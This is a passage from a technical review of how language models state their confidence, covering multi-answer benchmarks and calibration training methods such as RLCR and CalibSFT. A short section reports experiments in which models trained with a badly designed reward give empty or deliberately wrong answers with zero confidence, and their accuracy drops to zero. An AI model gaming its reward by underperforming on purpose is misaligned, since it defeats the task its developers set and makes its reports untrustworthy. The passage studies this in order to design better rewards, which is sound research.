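MACE has 12,000 questions about award winners, holders of political offices, administrative regions, types of number, rivers and languages. Each of these six domains has 500 questions each with one, two, four and six correct answers. All the questions ask the model to "name one" thing that meets a condition, and the condition controls the number of correct answers. For example, a question about an award can cover one year or several, and a question about rivers can list up to three rivers and ask for a country that any of them flows through. Most of the facts come from the database Wikidata, and annotators checked them for errors and missing answers. If a correct answer were missing from the answer key, a model that gave it would be marked wrong and look overconfident.

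The study tested 15 ways of measuring confidence. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one correct answer to 55.4% with two, 59.9% with four and 61.7% with six. Subtracting these accuracies from the published mean confidences gives the overconfidence of each method, in percentage points:

| Source of confidence | Mean confidence, one to six correct answers | One | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
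| Sampling agreement | 51.3% to 35.9% | +3.3 | −6.5 | −19.7 | −25.8 |
| Answer probability, corrected for length | 77.6% to 71.0% | +29.6 | +21.0 | +13.1 | +9.3 |
| P(True) | 79.2% to 75.4% | +31.2 | +23.6 | +16.9 | +13.7 |
| Verbalized, with the answer | 94.8% to 92.3% | +46.8 | +39.3 | +33.2 | +30.6 |
| Verbalized, after the answer | 63.6% to 54.4% | +15.6 | +5.5 | −3.8 | −7.3 |
| Verbalized, for several candidates | 81.9% to 56.9% | +33.9 | +18.5 | +2.2 | −4.8 |

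Confidence fell in every row while accuracy rose. Sampling agreement had been well calibrated on average but became severely underconfident. The figures for agreement are approximate, because accuracy is measured on a single answer generated without randomness and agreement on 20 random samples. For the methods that started out far too confident, confidence moved closer to accuracy. Verbalized confidence was still 30.6 points too high with six correct answers, but its overconfidence had shrunk by 16.2 points. Rising accuracy accounts for 13.7 of those points, and lower stated confidence for only 2.5.

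A smaller gap on multi-answer questions therefore doesn't show that a method handles them well. A better test is to mix questions with different numbers of answers and measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones (AUROC). When Wang, Ni and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-70B, the AUROC of sampling agreement fell from 0.802 on single-answer questions to 0.753 on the full mixture. Answer probability fell from 0.809 to 0.738, and verbalized confidence fell from 0.584 to 0.558, only slightly better than chance. The method that asks for several candidates, each with its own confidence, fell from 0.607 to 0.484. It ended up slightly worse than chance because it tended to give lower confidence to the questions the model answered more accurately.

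An earlier dataset, *MAQA* (2024), also showed a drop in AUROC when questions had several answers. The drop was much larger on its world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. *MAQA* attributes the difference to most AmbigQA questions inherently calling for a single answer. An ambiguous question may have only one correct answer once the reader settles on a meaning, whereas a question about headache drugs has several under any reading.

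### Why larger models lose more

As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B but by only 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop also grew with model size across the four Qwen2.5 models, at 1.2, 1.7, 3.7 and 5.6 points from smallest to largest. Agreement fell by 17.5 points for GPT-4o and by 3.6 for GPT-4o mini.

Wang, Ni and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the correct answers and so switch between them more often. A small model that has learned only one winner of a prize, for example, will keep naming that person even when many other answers would be correct. In support of this, confidence fell less in domains that were hard for the model, such as administrative regions.

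To test the explanation, they grouped each model's sampled answers by meaning and counted the groups with more than a minimal probability. Larger models had more such groups than smaller ones, and the difference grew with the number of correct answers. On single-answer questions, the rank correlation between this count and agreement was −0.82 for GPT-4o and −0.85 for DeepSeek-V3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count includes wrong answers, and the largest group's share tends to shrink when samples spread over more groups, whether or not the model knows the answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was only −0.39 on single-answer questions and −0.06 on questions with six answers, where agreement was lowest.

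Model size can't fully explain how far agreement fell. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama-3.1-70B, but its agreement fell only half as much, by 7.9 points. Models also differ in how strongly their later training concentrates probability on one reply. A model that can produce six correct answers but nearly always gives the same one will have high agreement.

### Adding up the probabilities

Wang, Ni and colleagues propose a remedy called Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which adds the probabilities of the sampled answers so that correct answers such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen both contribute to the score. One version first groups answers by meaning and ignores groups with little probability, but simply summing over all 20 samples works about as well.

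The next table gives AUROC on the full mixture of questions with one, two, four and six correct answers.

| Model | Sampling agreement | Answer probability | P(True) | Summed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 0.754 | 0.685 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.753 | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.752 | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
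| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.770 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.784 |

The sum beat all 15 existing methods on five of the six models, but by at most 0.017, and P(True) was clearly better on the sixth, Qwen2.5-32B. The sum's ranking accuracy also fell as the questions became more mixed, from 0.805 to 0.767 for Llama-3.1-70B, so it reduces the problem only slightly. On 500 single-answer questions from Natural Questions, the sum scored 0.756 and agreement scored 0.780.

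Despite its name, the sum isn't a probability, because it counts a repeated answer each time it appears and can therefore exceed 1. About 10% of Llama-3.1-70B's answer groups had totals of 1 or more. The score still falls when several correct answers split the probability. If the model words each drug in only one way and its probabilities match the shares in the headache example, the correct answers contribute 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 for the Tylenol question, but 12 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 = 9.0 for the open question.

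More generally, if the model gives its possible answers the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected total over M samples is

expected total = M × Σ pᵢ²

because an answer with probability pᵢ appears about M × pᵢ times and adds pᵢ each time. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two random samples are the same, so the remedy is itself a kind of agreement measure. Unlike the share of the most common answer, it gives some credit when the remaining samples also agree with each other. If 12 samples named ibuprofen and the other 8 were all different, with a probability of 0.05 each, the total would be 7.6 instead of about 9. But the total would also be about 9 if the six samples that named acetaminophen had all named the same wrong drug. The sum can't tell a second correct answer from a popular mistake.

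AUROC depends only on the order of these totals, so it doesn't show that they are on the wrong scale. Researchers would have to convert the totals to probabilities, using questions with known answers, before measuring their calibration.

### Judging one answer at a time

P(True) and verbalized confidence can in principle avoid the competition between answers, because each measures confidence that a particular answer is correct. A model can therefore be highly confident in both ibuprofen and acetaminophen. Lin and colleagues list handling multiple correct answers as an advantage of both methods, but their trained version of P(True) was still very underconfident on the Multi-answer questions of CalibratedMath.

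On MACE, P(True) depended less on the number of correct answers than agreement did. For some models it rose along with accuracy, as it should. As the number of correct answers went from one to six, P(True) rose from 69.5% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, the model on which it had the best AUROC, and from 64.3% to 70.4% for GPT-4o, where the researchers estimated it from repeated True/False replies. But it fell from 53.1% to 45.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

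A method's average confidence can also stay stable while its ranking of answers becomes less reliable. For Llama-3.1-70B, mean P(True) fell by only 3.8 points, but its AUROC on the mixture fell from 0.729 to 0.667, a larger drop than agreement had.

Showing a model other possible answers before it judges one has mixed effects. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing a model five of its own samples considerably improved P(True) on short-answer tasks. On MACE, a list of candidates raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.667 to 0.711 for Llama-3.1-70B but lowered it from 0.770 to 0.748 for Qwen2.5-32B. The list also raised Llama-3.1-70B's mean confidence on six-answer questions from 75.4% to 87.8%, nearly doubling its overconfidence on them.

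Judging each answer separately is useful only if the model can recognize a wrong answer, including its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models gave similar confidence to correct and incorrect answers on MMLU. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, but as high as 60% when it presented the same answer as the model's own. If a model approves most of its own answers, its confidence won't fall when a question has several correct answers, but it also won't show which answers are wrong.

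### When a random guess is usually right

A model can answer some multi-answer questions correctly without knowing much. In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example, which is to ask for a composite integer (a product of two smaller whole numbers) from 1 to 100. Of these 100 integers, 74 are composite, so a model that picks at random is right 74% of the time.

This affects P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained it on the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. A model that picks integers at random would get about 22 of 30 right, so it would count as mostly "knowing" the answer in the training data. A P(IK) of 0.74 would be a perfectly calibrated forecast of success but a misleading measure of knowledge.

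Confidence measured after the answer can separate the two. A model that can recognize composite numbers should be nearly certain that 51 is right, since it is 3 × 17, and that 53 is wrong. If it judges every number correctly, its Brier score is 0 and its AUROC is 1, even if it picked the numbers at random. A model that can't recognize them scores best by stating a confidence of 0.74 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.5.

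Researchers can also apply the chance correction for multiple-choice questions here, replacing 1/K with the success rate of a random guess. An accuracy of 90% on Evans's question then becomes (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 62%. The correction assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge picks at random from a known range, which often isn't true. For one question in CalibratedMath, the correct answer is "any prime number below 208". A random integer from 1 to 207 is prime 22% of the time, but a model that always answers 2 is right every time, whatever the upper limit. Its score would still be 100% after the correction, even though this strategy requires knowing only one prime number.

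MACE's number questions prevent this shortcut by asking for a number within a narrow interval somewhere below a million. On its other questions, lucky guesses are still possible. If a model knows who has won a prize but not when, it is more likely to name a valid winner for a six-year period than for a single year. Wang, Ni and colleagues argue that the questions stay comparable in difficulty because they share a template, but part of the rise in accuracy from 48.0% to 61.7% may come from models with partial knowledge guessing correctly more often. Whatever the reason for the rise, a calibrated model should become more confident.

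### Choosing every correct option

Naming one correct answer is a different task from finding all of them. A model that always names ibuprofen answers the headache question perfectly but would fail if it had to list every suitable drug. A list also involves more than one kind of confidence, because each item has a probability of being correct and the whole list has a probability of being complete and free of errors. The item probabilities add up to the expected number of correct items, which can be well above 1.

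*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions that ask for every correct option. Each question has between 3 and 16 options, at least two of them correct, and the subjects include law, news and biomedicine. The best model, o3, chose exactly the right set on only 41.8% of the questions, though 87.5% of the options it selected were correct and it found 81.2% of the correct ones. Exact match is a demanding measure, since a model that judges each of ten options correctly 92% of the time, independently, gets all ten right only 43% of the time.

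Nearly all the models chose too few options. Llama-3.1-70B chose about one too few per question on average, and its exact-match score was 17.9%. GPT-4.1's average shortfall was only 0.04 options, but it chose the right number on just 45.5% of the questions. Choosing too many options on some questions offset choosing too few on others, just as errors in opposite directions cancel out in signed overconfidence.

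Stating the number of correct options in the prompt raised exact match from 33.0% to 54.0%, averaged over three models. Asking about each option separately did not help, as exact match was 30.5% and the shortfall grew from 0.25 to 0.64 options per question. On the single-answer questions of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, separate judgments gave the options far too much confidence in total. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and questions, and one asked for a choice while the other asked for a confidence. Together they suggest that separate judgments don't reliably produce the right number of correct answers.

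For seven smaller models, Xu, Cui and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters and selected every letter above a threshold. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so if five options are correct, their letters can average at most 0.2, and a threshold that works for two correct options may exclude most of the five. All seven models chose too few options, by 0.9 to 2.4 per question. A method called Choice Funnel improves on this by selecting options in several rounds, adapting the threshold and correcting for the model's preference for certain letters. It raised exact match by up to 29% over rival methods.

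### Stating a distribution

For some questions, the correct answer is a set of probabilities. If a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles, a calibrated prediction for a random draw is 49.7% blue and 50.3% red. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' next-token probabilities match such values. For the marble example, GPT-4o assigned red a probability of 99.7%.

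The study used 165,000 generated problems of this kind and prompted the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous color beat every model. The rule's probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average (converted from the study's distance measure), compared with 21 for GPT-3.5, the best model, and 28 for GPT-4o. The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o mini favored purple for all 100 combinations of numbers.

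Training to follow instructions raised the total probability on the valid colors, so the models were more likely to give a valid answer. But it also concentrated that probability on one color, which left the distributions with less than half the entropy they should have had. These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and they concern the probabilities a model uses to choose its next word. They don't show that GPT-4o would have written "99.7%" if asked for the chance of drawing red. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) argues that models can be trained to match such distributions.

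A written distribution can also help on questions with a single correct answer. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, asked models to divide a probability of 1 among all possible answers instead of stating their confidence in one. For open-ended questions, the models put the probability of unlisted answers under "none of the above". The table compares the two prompts for GPT-4.1.

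| Question set | Accuracy, one confidence | Calibration error, one confidence | Calibration error, distribution | AUROC, one confidence | AUROC, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 94% | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.679 | 0.812 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 81% | 0.172 | 0.045 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| HotpotQA (trivia in several steps) | 68% | 0.290 | 0.170 | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | 67% | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.629 | 0.663 |
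| MedXpertQA (hard medical exams) | 42% | 0.564 | 0.290 | 0.551 | 0.656 |

Calibration improved on the four harder sets and became slightly worse on the easiest. Considering the alternatives seems to have helped GPT-4.1 recognize doubtful answers, because AUROC improved on all five sets. A general drop in confidence could explain the calibration changes but not the improvement in AUROC. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B had a worse Brier score and calibration error when it gave a distribution over answers than when it gave a single confidence.

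The probabilities should add up to 1 when only one answer can be correct. On the headache question, this rule would force ibuprofen and acetaminophen to split that total, so they couldn't both get a high probability even though both are correct. Judging each answer separately avoids this problem.

### Training models to give several answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. They used reinforcement learning with the reward

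reward = Σ yᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

where K is the number of answers, qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first term rewards each correct answer. The second is the Brier score averaged over the answers, so the model gains by stating the true probability of each.

On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases for which several diagnoses can count as correct, the multi-answer model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses in each set of three. Three separate samples from the single-answer model, which was trained to give one answer with a confidence, contained an average of 0.65. However, the multi-answer model's first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Both models' confidence in that answer was well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.01 and 0.02. On programming tasks, the multi-answer model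 had a lower calibration error than the single-answer model, but it was still poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.37.

Puri and colleagues also measured confidence that at least one answer in a set is correct. The calculation depends on whether the answers exclude each other. In one of their examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. If only one diagnosis can be correct, the three confidences add up, and the model is certain that the answer is in its list. If several can be correct, and independently of each other, the probability that at least one is correct is

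1 − (1 − 0.40)(1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.30) = 0.71

so the same three numbers imply either 100% or 71% confidence in the set.

The model handled this distinction poorly on a version of HotpotQA from which the researchers had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer. Each question had one correct answer, and the model's three answers included it only 27% of the time. A calibrated model would have given its three answers a total confidence of about 0.27 on average. The trained model strongly tended to make its confidences add up to 1, and its calibration error for the whole set was 0.44. If all of that error was overconfidence, the total averaged about 0.71, so the model sometimes left some probability unassigned, but far too little. Its calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The reward penalizes totals that are too high, but Puri and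 colleagues found that the model produced low totals too rarely during training to learn to use them.

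## How models are trained to state their confidence

To train a model to state its confidence, researchers need a target confidence for each answer. The ideal target is the probability that the answer is correct, but a grader can only observe whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers either estimate the probability by averaging results over similar questions or repeated answers to the same question, or train on each right-or-wrong result and let the errors average out over many training examples.

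### Sub-task labels in CalibratedMath

For each of the 109 sub-tasks in Add-subtract, Lin and colleagues generated 100 similar questions, recorded GPT-3's answers, and labeled every question with the share GPT-3 got right. If GPT-3 got 44 of 100 questions like "What is 7 less than 58?" right, each of the 100 received the label 44%, whether or not GPT-3 had answered it correctly.

This produced about 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to write the label after the question and answer. They kept the answers fixed, so GPT-3 could improve its score only by stating better confidences. In the version that used five words instead of percentages, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest".

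A sub-task label is wrong for any question that is much easier or harder than the rest of its sub-task. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label if the other questions in its sub-task are hard. Lin and colleagues also describe a sub-task with two questions, one answered correctly and one incorrectly, so both get the label 50%. A model that states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one has a perfect Brier score of 0, but training penalizes it for missing the labels. A model that matches the labels has a worse Brier score of 0.25.

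Sub-task labels work well if the questions in each sub-task are about equally hard. The more difficulty varies within a sub-task, the worse the expected Brier score is compared with stating each question's own probability. Suppose GPT-3 has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a sub-task and a 10% chance in the other half. The label is 50% for every question, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, whereas stating each question's own probability would give 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the probabilities within the sub-task.

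Lin and colleagues stopped training GPT-3 early to limit overfitting to the confidence labels. During training, they compared its stated confidence with both the labels and the actual correctness of each answer. After about 2,700 examples, its confidence was still getting closer to the labels, but its Brier score on the training questions had stopped improving or was getting worse. They used this result to decide when to stop, without looking at the evaluation sets.

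GPT-3 could also learn the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning. For each evaluation question, Lin and colleagues put up to 50 random Add-subtract examples, with their answers and labels, into the prompt. Calibration was visibly poor with few examples, began to improve at 25 and was close to the fine-tuned model's at 50. They drew new examples for every question because GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the most recent example when the set was fixed. The comparison slightly favors prompting because the prompted model's confidence was an average of its five most likely outputs, weighted by their probabilities, while the fine-tuned model's came from a single output. Averaging helped the fine-tuned model only a little, but Lin and colleagues note that it matters more when there are few examples.

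### Labels for single answers and single questions

For their trained version of P(True), Lin and colleagues used the same questions and answers but labelled each answer "True" or "False". "10 × 10 = 100" is therefore labelled "True", however badly GPT-3 does on other multiplications. The training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If 44 of 100 answers are right and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, it minimizes this loss by giving "True" a probability of 0.44 each time. If it can distinguish some of them, it can lower the loss further by giving them different probabilities, so researchers don't have to group the questions in advance.

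The drawback of True/False labels is that early stopping no longer works in the same way. With sub-task labels, the gap between the training loss and the Brier score shows when the model has begun to overfit the labels. The training loss on True/False labels already measures correctness, so a model that memorizes individual answers seems to keep improving. Lin and colleagues suspect that this overfitting is why P(True) did worse than verbalized confidence on Multi-answer.

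P(IK) comes before any answer, so Kadavath and colleagues needed a label for each question, which they took from its 30 sampled answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The average cross-entropy for a prediction q is then

−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 2/3, the share of right answers. With 30 samples, the standard error of that share is up to 9 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues trained on unusually large batches of 7,680 examples because the labels were so noisy.

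Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They read this output at the last token of the question and trained it together with the rest of the model. They had also tried asking "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and having the model write its confidence in steps of 10%. They hoped that examples in the prompt would help this written version on new kinds of task, but early experiments showed no major gains. On new questions from TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used to train P(IK), the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated, and its AUROC was 0.864 for separating questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest.

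### A reward for stating the true probability

Supervised training needs a target confidence for every training example, while reinforcement learning needs only a rule for scoring responses. Lin and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning in 2022 as a more flexible approach for future work. Developers already use it to train reasoning models, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful solution.

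Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong and states a confidence c. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

The model writes 32 responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

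| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. As shown earlier, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²
= p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. That reward is then p², which rises with p. If the model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.16.

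The reward needs a separate term for accuracy. If it were only −(c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model could get the maximum reward of 0 by giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer well. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence, and not to the reasoning or the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

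Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes a confidence c by −log c if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong, the expected reward for honest confidence is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the expected reward for an honest attempt with probability p of being correct is 0 at p = 0, negative for small p, and positive only once p exceeds about 0.65. Below that point, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and has to predict the next. It may also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave the invalid answer, while the one trained with the Brier score was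 right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. On HotpotQA, training with the logarithmic score did not cause this problem, though accuracy and calibration were slightly worse than with the Brier score.

### How well the reward works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model without earlier instruction training, separately on HotpotQA and mathematics. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness.

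| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The model trained only on correctness gave nearly every HotpotQA answer a confidence between 90% and 100%, so its calibration error of 0.37 was equal to the share of its answers that were wrong. The model trained with RLCR gave a much wider range of confidence scores, and its AUROC shows that these scores helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

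The reward accounted for most of the improvement on HotpotQA. When the model trained only on correctness was asked to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

Training a second model to judge the first one's answers also works well. On mathematics, such a classifier matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. However, this method requires running two large models.

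Although the reward favors accurate answers in theory, accuracy can suffer in practice. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on six mathematics benchmarks. RLCR's average accuracy was lower by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 points for a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One possible reason is that, at a stated confidence of c, a right answer earns only 2c more reward than a wrong one. At 10% confidence the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 when the reward depends on correctness alone. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard questions, getting them right therefore adds little to its reward.

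Lee and Lee ask the model for a separate confidence in its reasoning, r. They subtract a multiple of (c − r)² from the reward when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and lowered calibration error, for example from 0.22 to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B. But stating the true probability is no longer the best strategy. If both multiples are λ, the model does best by setting r = pc, and the expected reward then peaks at

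c = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is below p unless p is 0 or 1. With λ = 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being right should get a confidence of 40%. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps models that are overconfident.

### Why confidence stays near the top

A reward can teach a model to state low confidence only if the model sometimes does so during training. Wang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that current reasoning models rarely do. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. In all three models, fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

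They show why this slows learning. Treat each possible confidence as an option i that the model picks with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the expected reward for that option and J the model's average expected reward. Training changes the raw score that determines πᵢ in proportion to

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

so a confidence that the model rarely states is reinforced only weakly, however good it would be. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 98 times in 100 and 30% confidence the other two times. The expected calibration reward is −0.21 for 30% and −0.63 for 95%, so 30% is far better. Yet the push towards it is only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model stated the two confidences equally often, the push would be about 0.11, or 13 times as strong. With eight responses per question, as in their experiments, the model would state 30% at least once on only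 about 15% of such questions.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted its stated confidence between a few common values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without better separating right answers from wrong ones. Two other training methods showed the same pattern.

The gap between benchmarks mentioned earlier comes from this RLCR model. Its accuracy fell from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.75% on the harder MinervaMath, so the reported 39.1% drop is in percentage points. If all the published figures describe the same run, the 9.7% drop in mean confidence must also be in points. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the calibration error, which was 0.075 on MATH-500 and 0.231 on MinervaMath, and a relative drop of 9.7% would not fit within those limits. With a 9.7-point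 drop, the same limits put mean confidence at about 84% on MATH-500 and 74% on MinervaMath. The model was about 7 points underconfident on the easier benchmark and 22 points overconfident on the harder one. This is a clear hard-easy effect, and it remained after training meant to remove miscalibration.

The failure is only partial, since the model's average AUROC across eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.719 before RLCR training to 0.824 after it. The severity of the problem may also depend on the starting model. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, its calibration error was still 0.23, compared with 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B. This gap fits the diagnosis, but the two models differ in many other ways.

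### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and calculate the question's success rate s, the share of responses that are right. The target for each response is

target = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × z

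where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 60% of the responses to a question are right, each right response gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate.

Mixing the success rate with correctness is a compromise. The success rate alone would give right and wrong answers to the same question identical targets, while correctness alone would separate them fully but make the targets vary much more. The mixed targets have about a quarter of the variance of correctness-only targets and still keep right and wrong answers 0.5 apart. But they are not the correct probabilities for individual responses. If the model's reasoning shows that an answer is certainly wrong, its confidence should be 0 even when the question's success rate is 60%.

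The model solves many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. Training on all of them would replace one cluster of stated confidences with two, near 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues therefore select 34,900 responses from more than 1.8 million, with the same number for each of 100 target values. The model learns confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

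Because the selection is balanced, the average confidence target is about 0.5, whatever the model's actual accuracy. After CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B answered 94.6% of GSM8K questions correctly, but its calibration error had risen from 0.034 to 0.306. With so few wrong answers, nearly all of that error must be underconfidence. Reinforcement learning then reduced the error to 0.028.

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR worked better than RLCR alone. Averaged over the eight mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. On MinervaMath, calibration error fell from 0.231 to 0.120. Average confidence also followed difficulty more closely, with its correlation with accuracy across the benchmarks rising from 0.77 to 0.96. CalibSFT improved average calibration and AUROC for all four other reinforcement learning methods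 that Wang and colleagues tried, though not on every benchmark.

Calibration error also depended on the confidence scale. With CalibSFT and RLCR, the error on mathematics was 0.086 when the model stated probabilities to two decimal places and 0.159 when it chose between "low", "medium" and "high". Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts "high" as 0.75 even for a model that is right 95% of the time.

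### Confidence before and after reasoning

CalibSFT combines a question's success rate and an answer's correctness in one target. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses them as separate targets for two confidences, one stated before the model starts to reason and the other after it has answered. The early target is the share of correct answers in a group of responses to the same question, and the late target is whether the particular answer is correct. If six of ten responses are correct, the early target is 0.6 for all ten, and the late target is 1 for the six correct responses and 0 for the other four.

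Before reasoning, a model can't know which answer it will give, so training its confidence at that point on whether a single answer is correct still rewards it for stating its true success rate. This target is noisier than the success rate across a group of sampled answers. Training the confidence it states after reasoning on the group's success rate is worse in principle, because it penalizes the model for using what it learned from its reasoning.

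When Finlay and colleagues used all the rewards from the start, the early confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. The training algorithm compares responses to the same question, which all have the same target for early confidence. If their early confidences are also nearly the same, their rewards are too, and the algorithm has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues describe a very similar problem. Finlay and colleagues prevented the collapse by first training the early confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

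CALIBER was compared with simplified versions of earlier methods, using the same mathematics training data for all of them. CALIBER's scores are for the late confidence.

| Confidence stated | Target | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | None | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| After the answer | Single answer (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
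| After the answer | Group | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After the answer | Half group, half single answer | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before reasoning | Group | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Both (CALIBER) | Group before, single answer after | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

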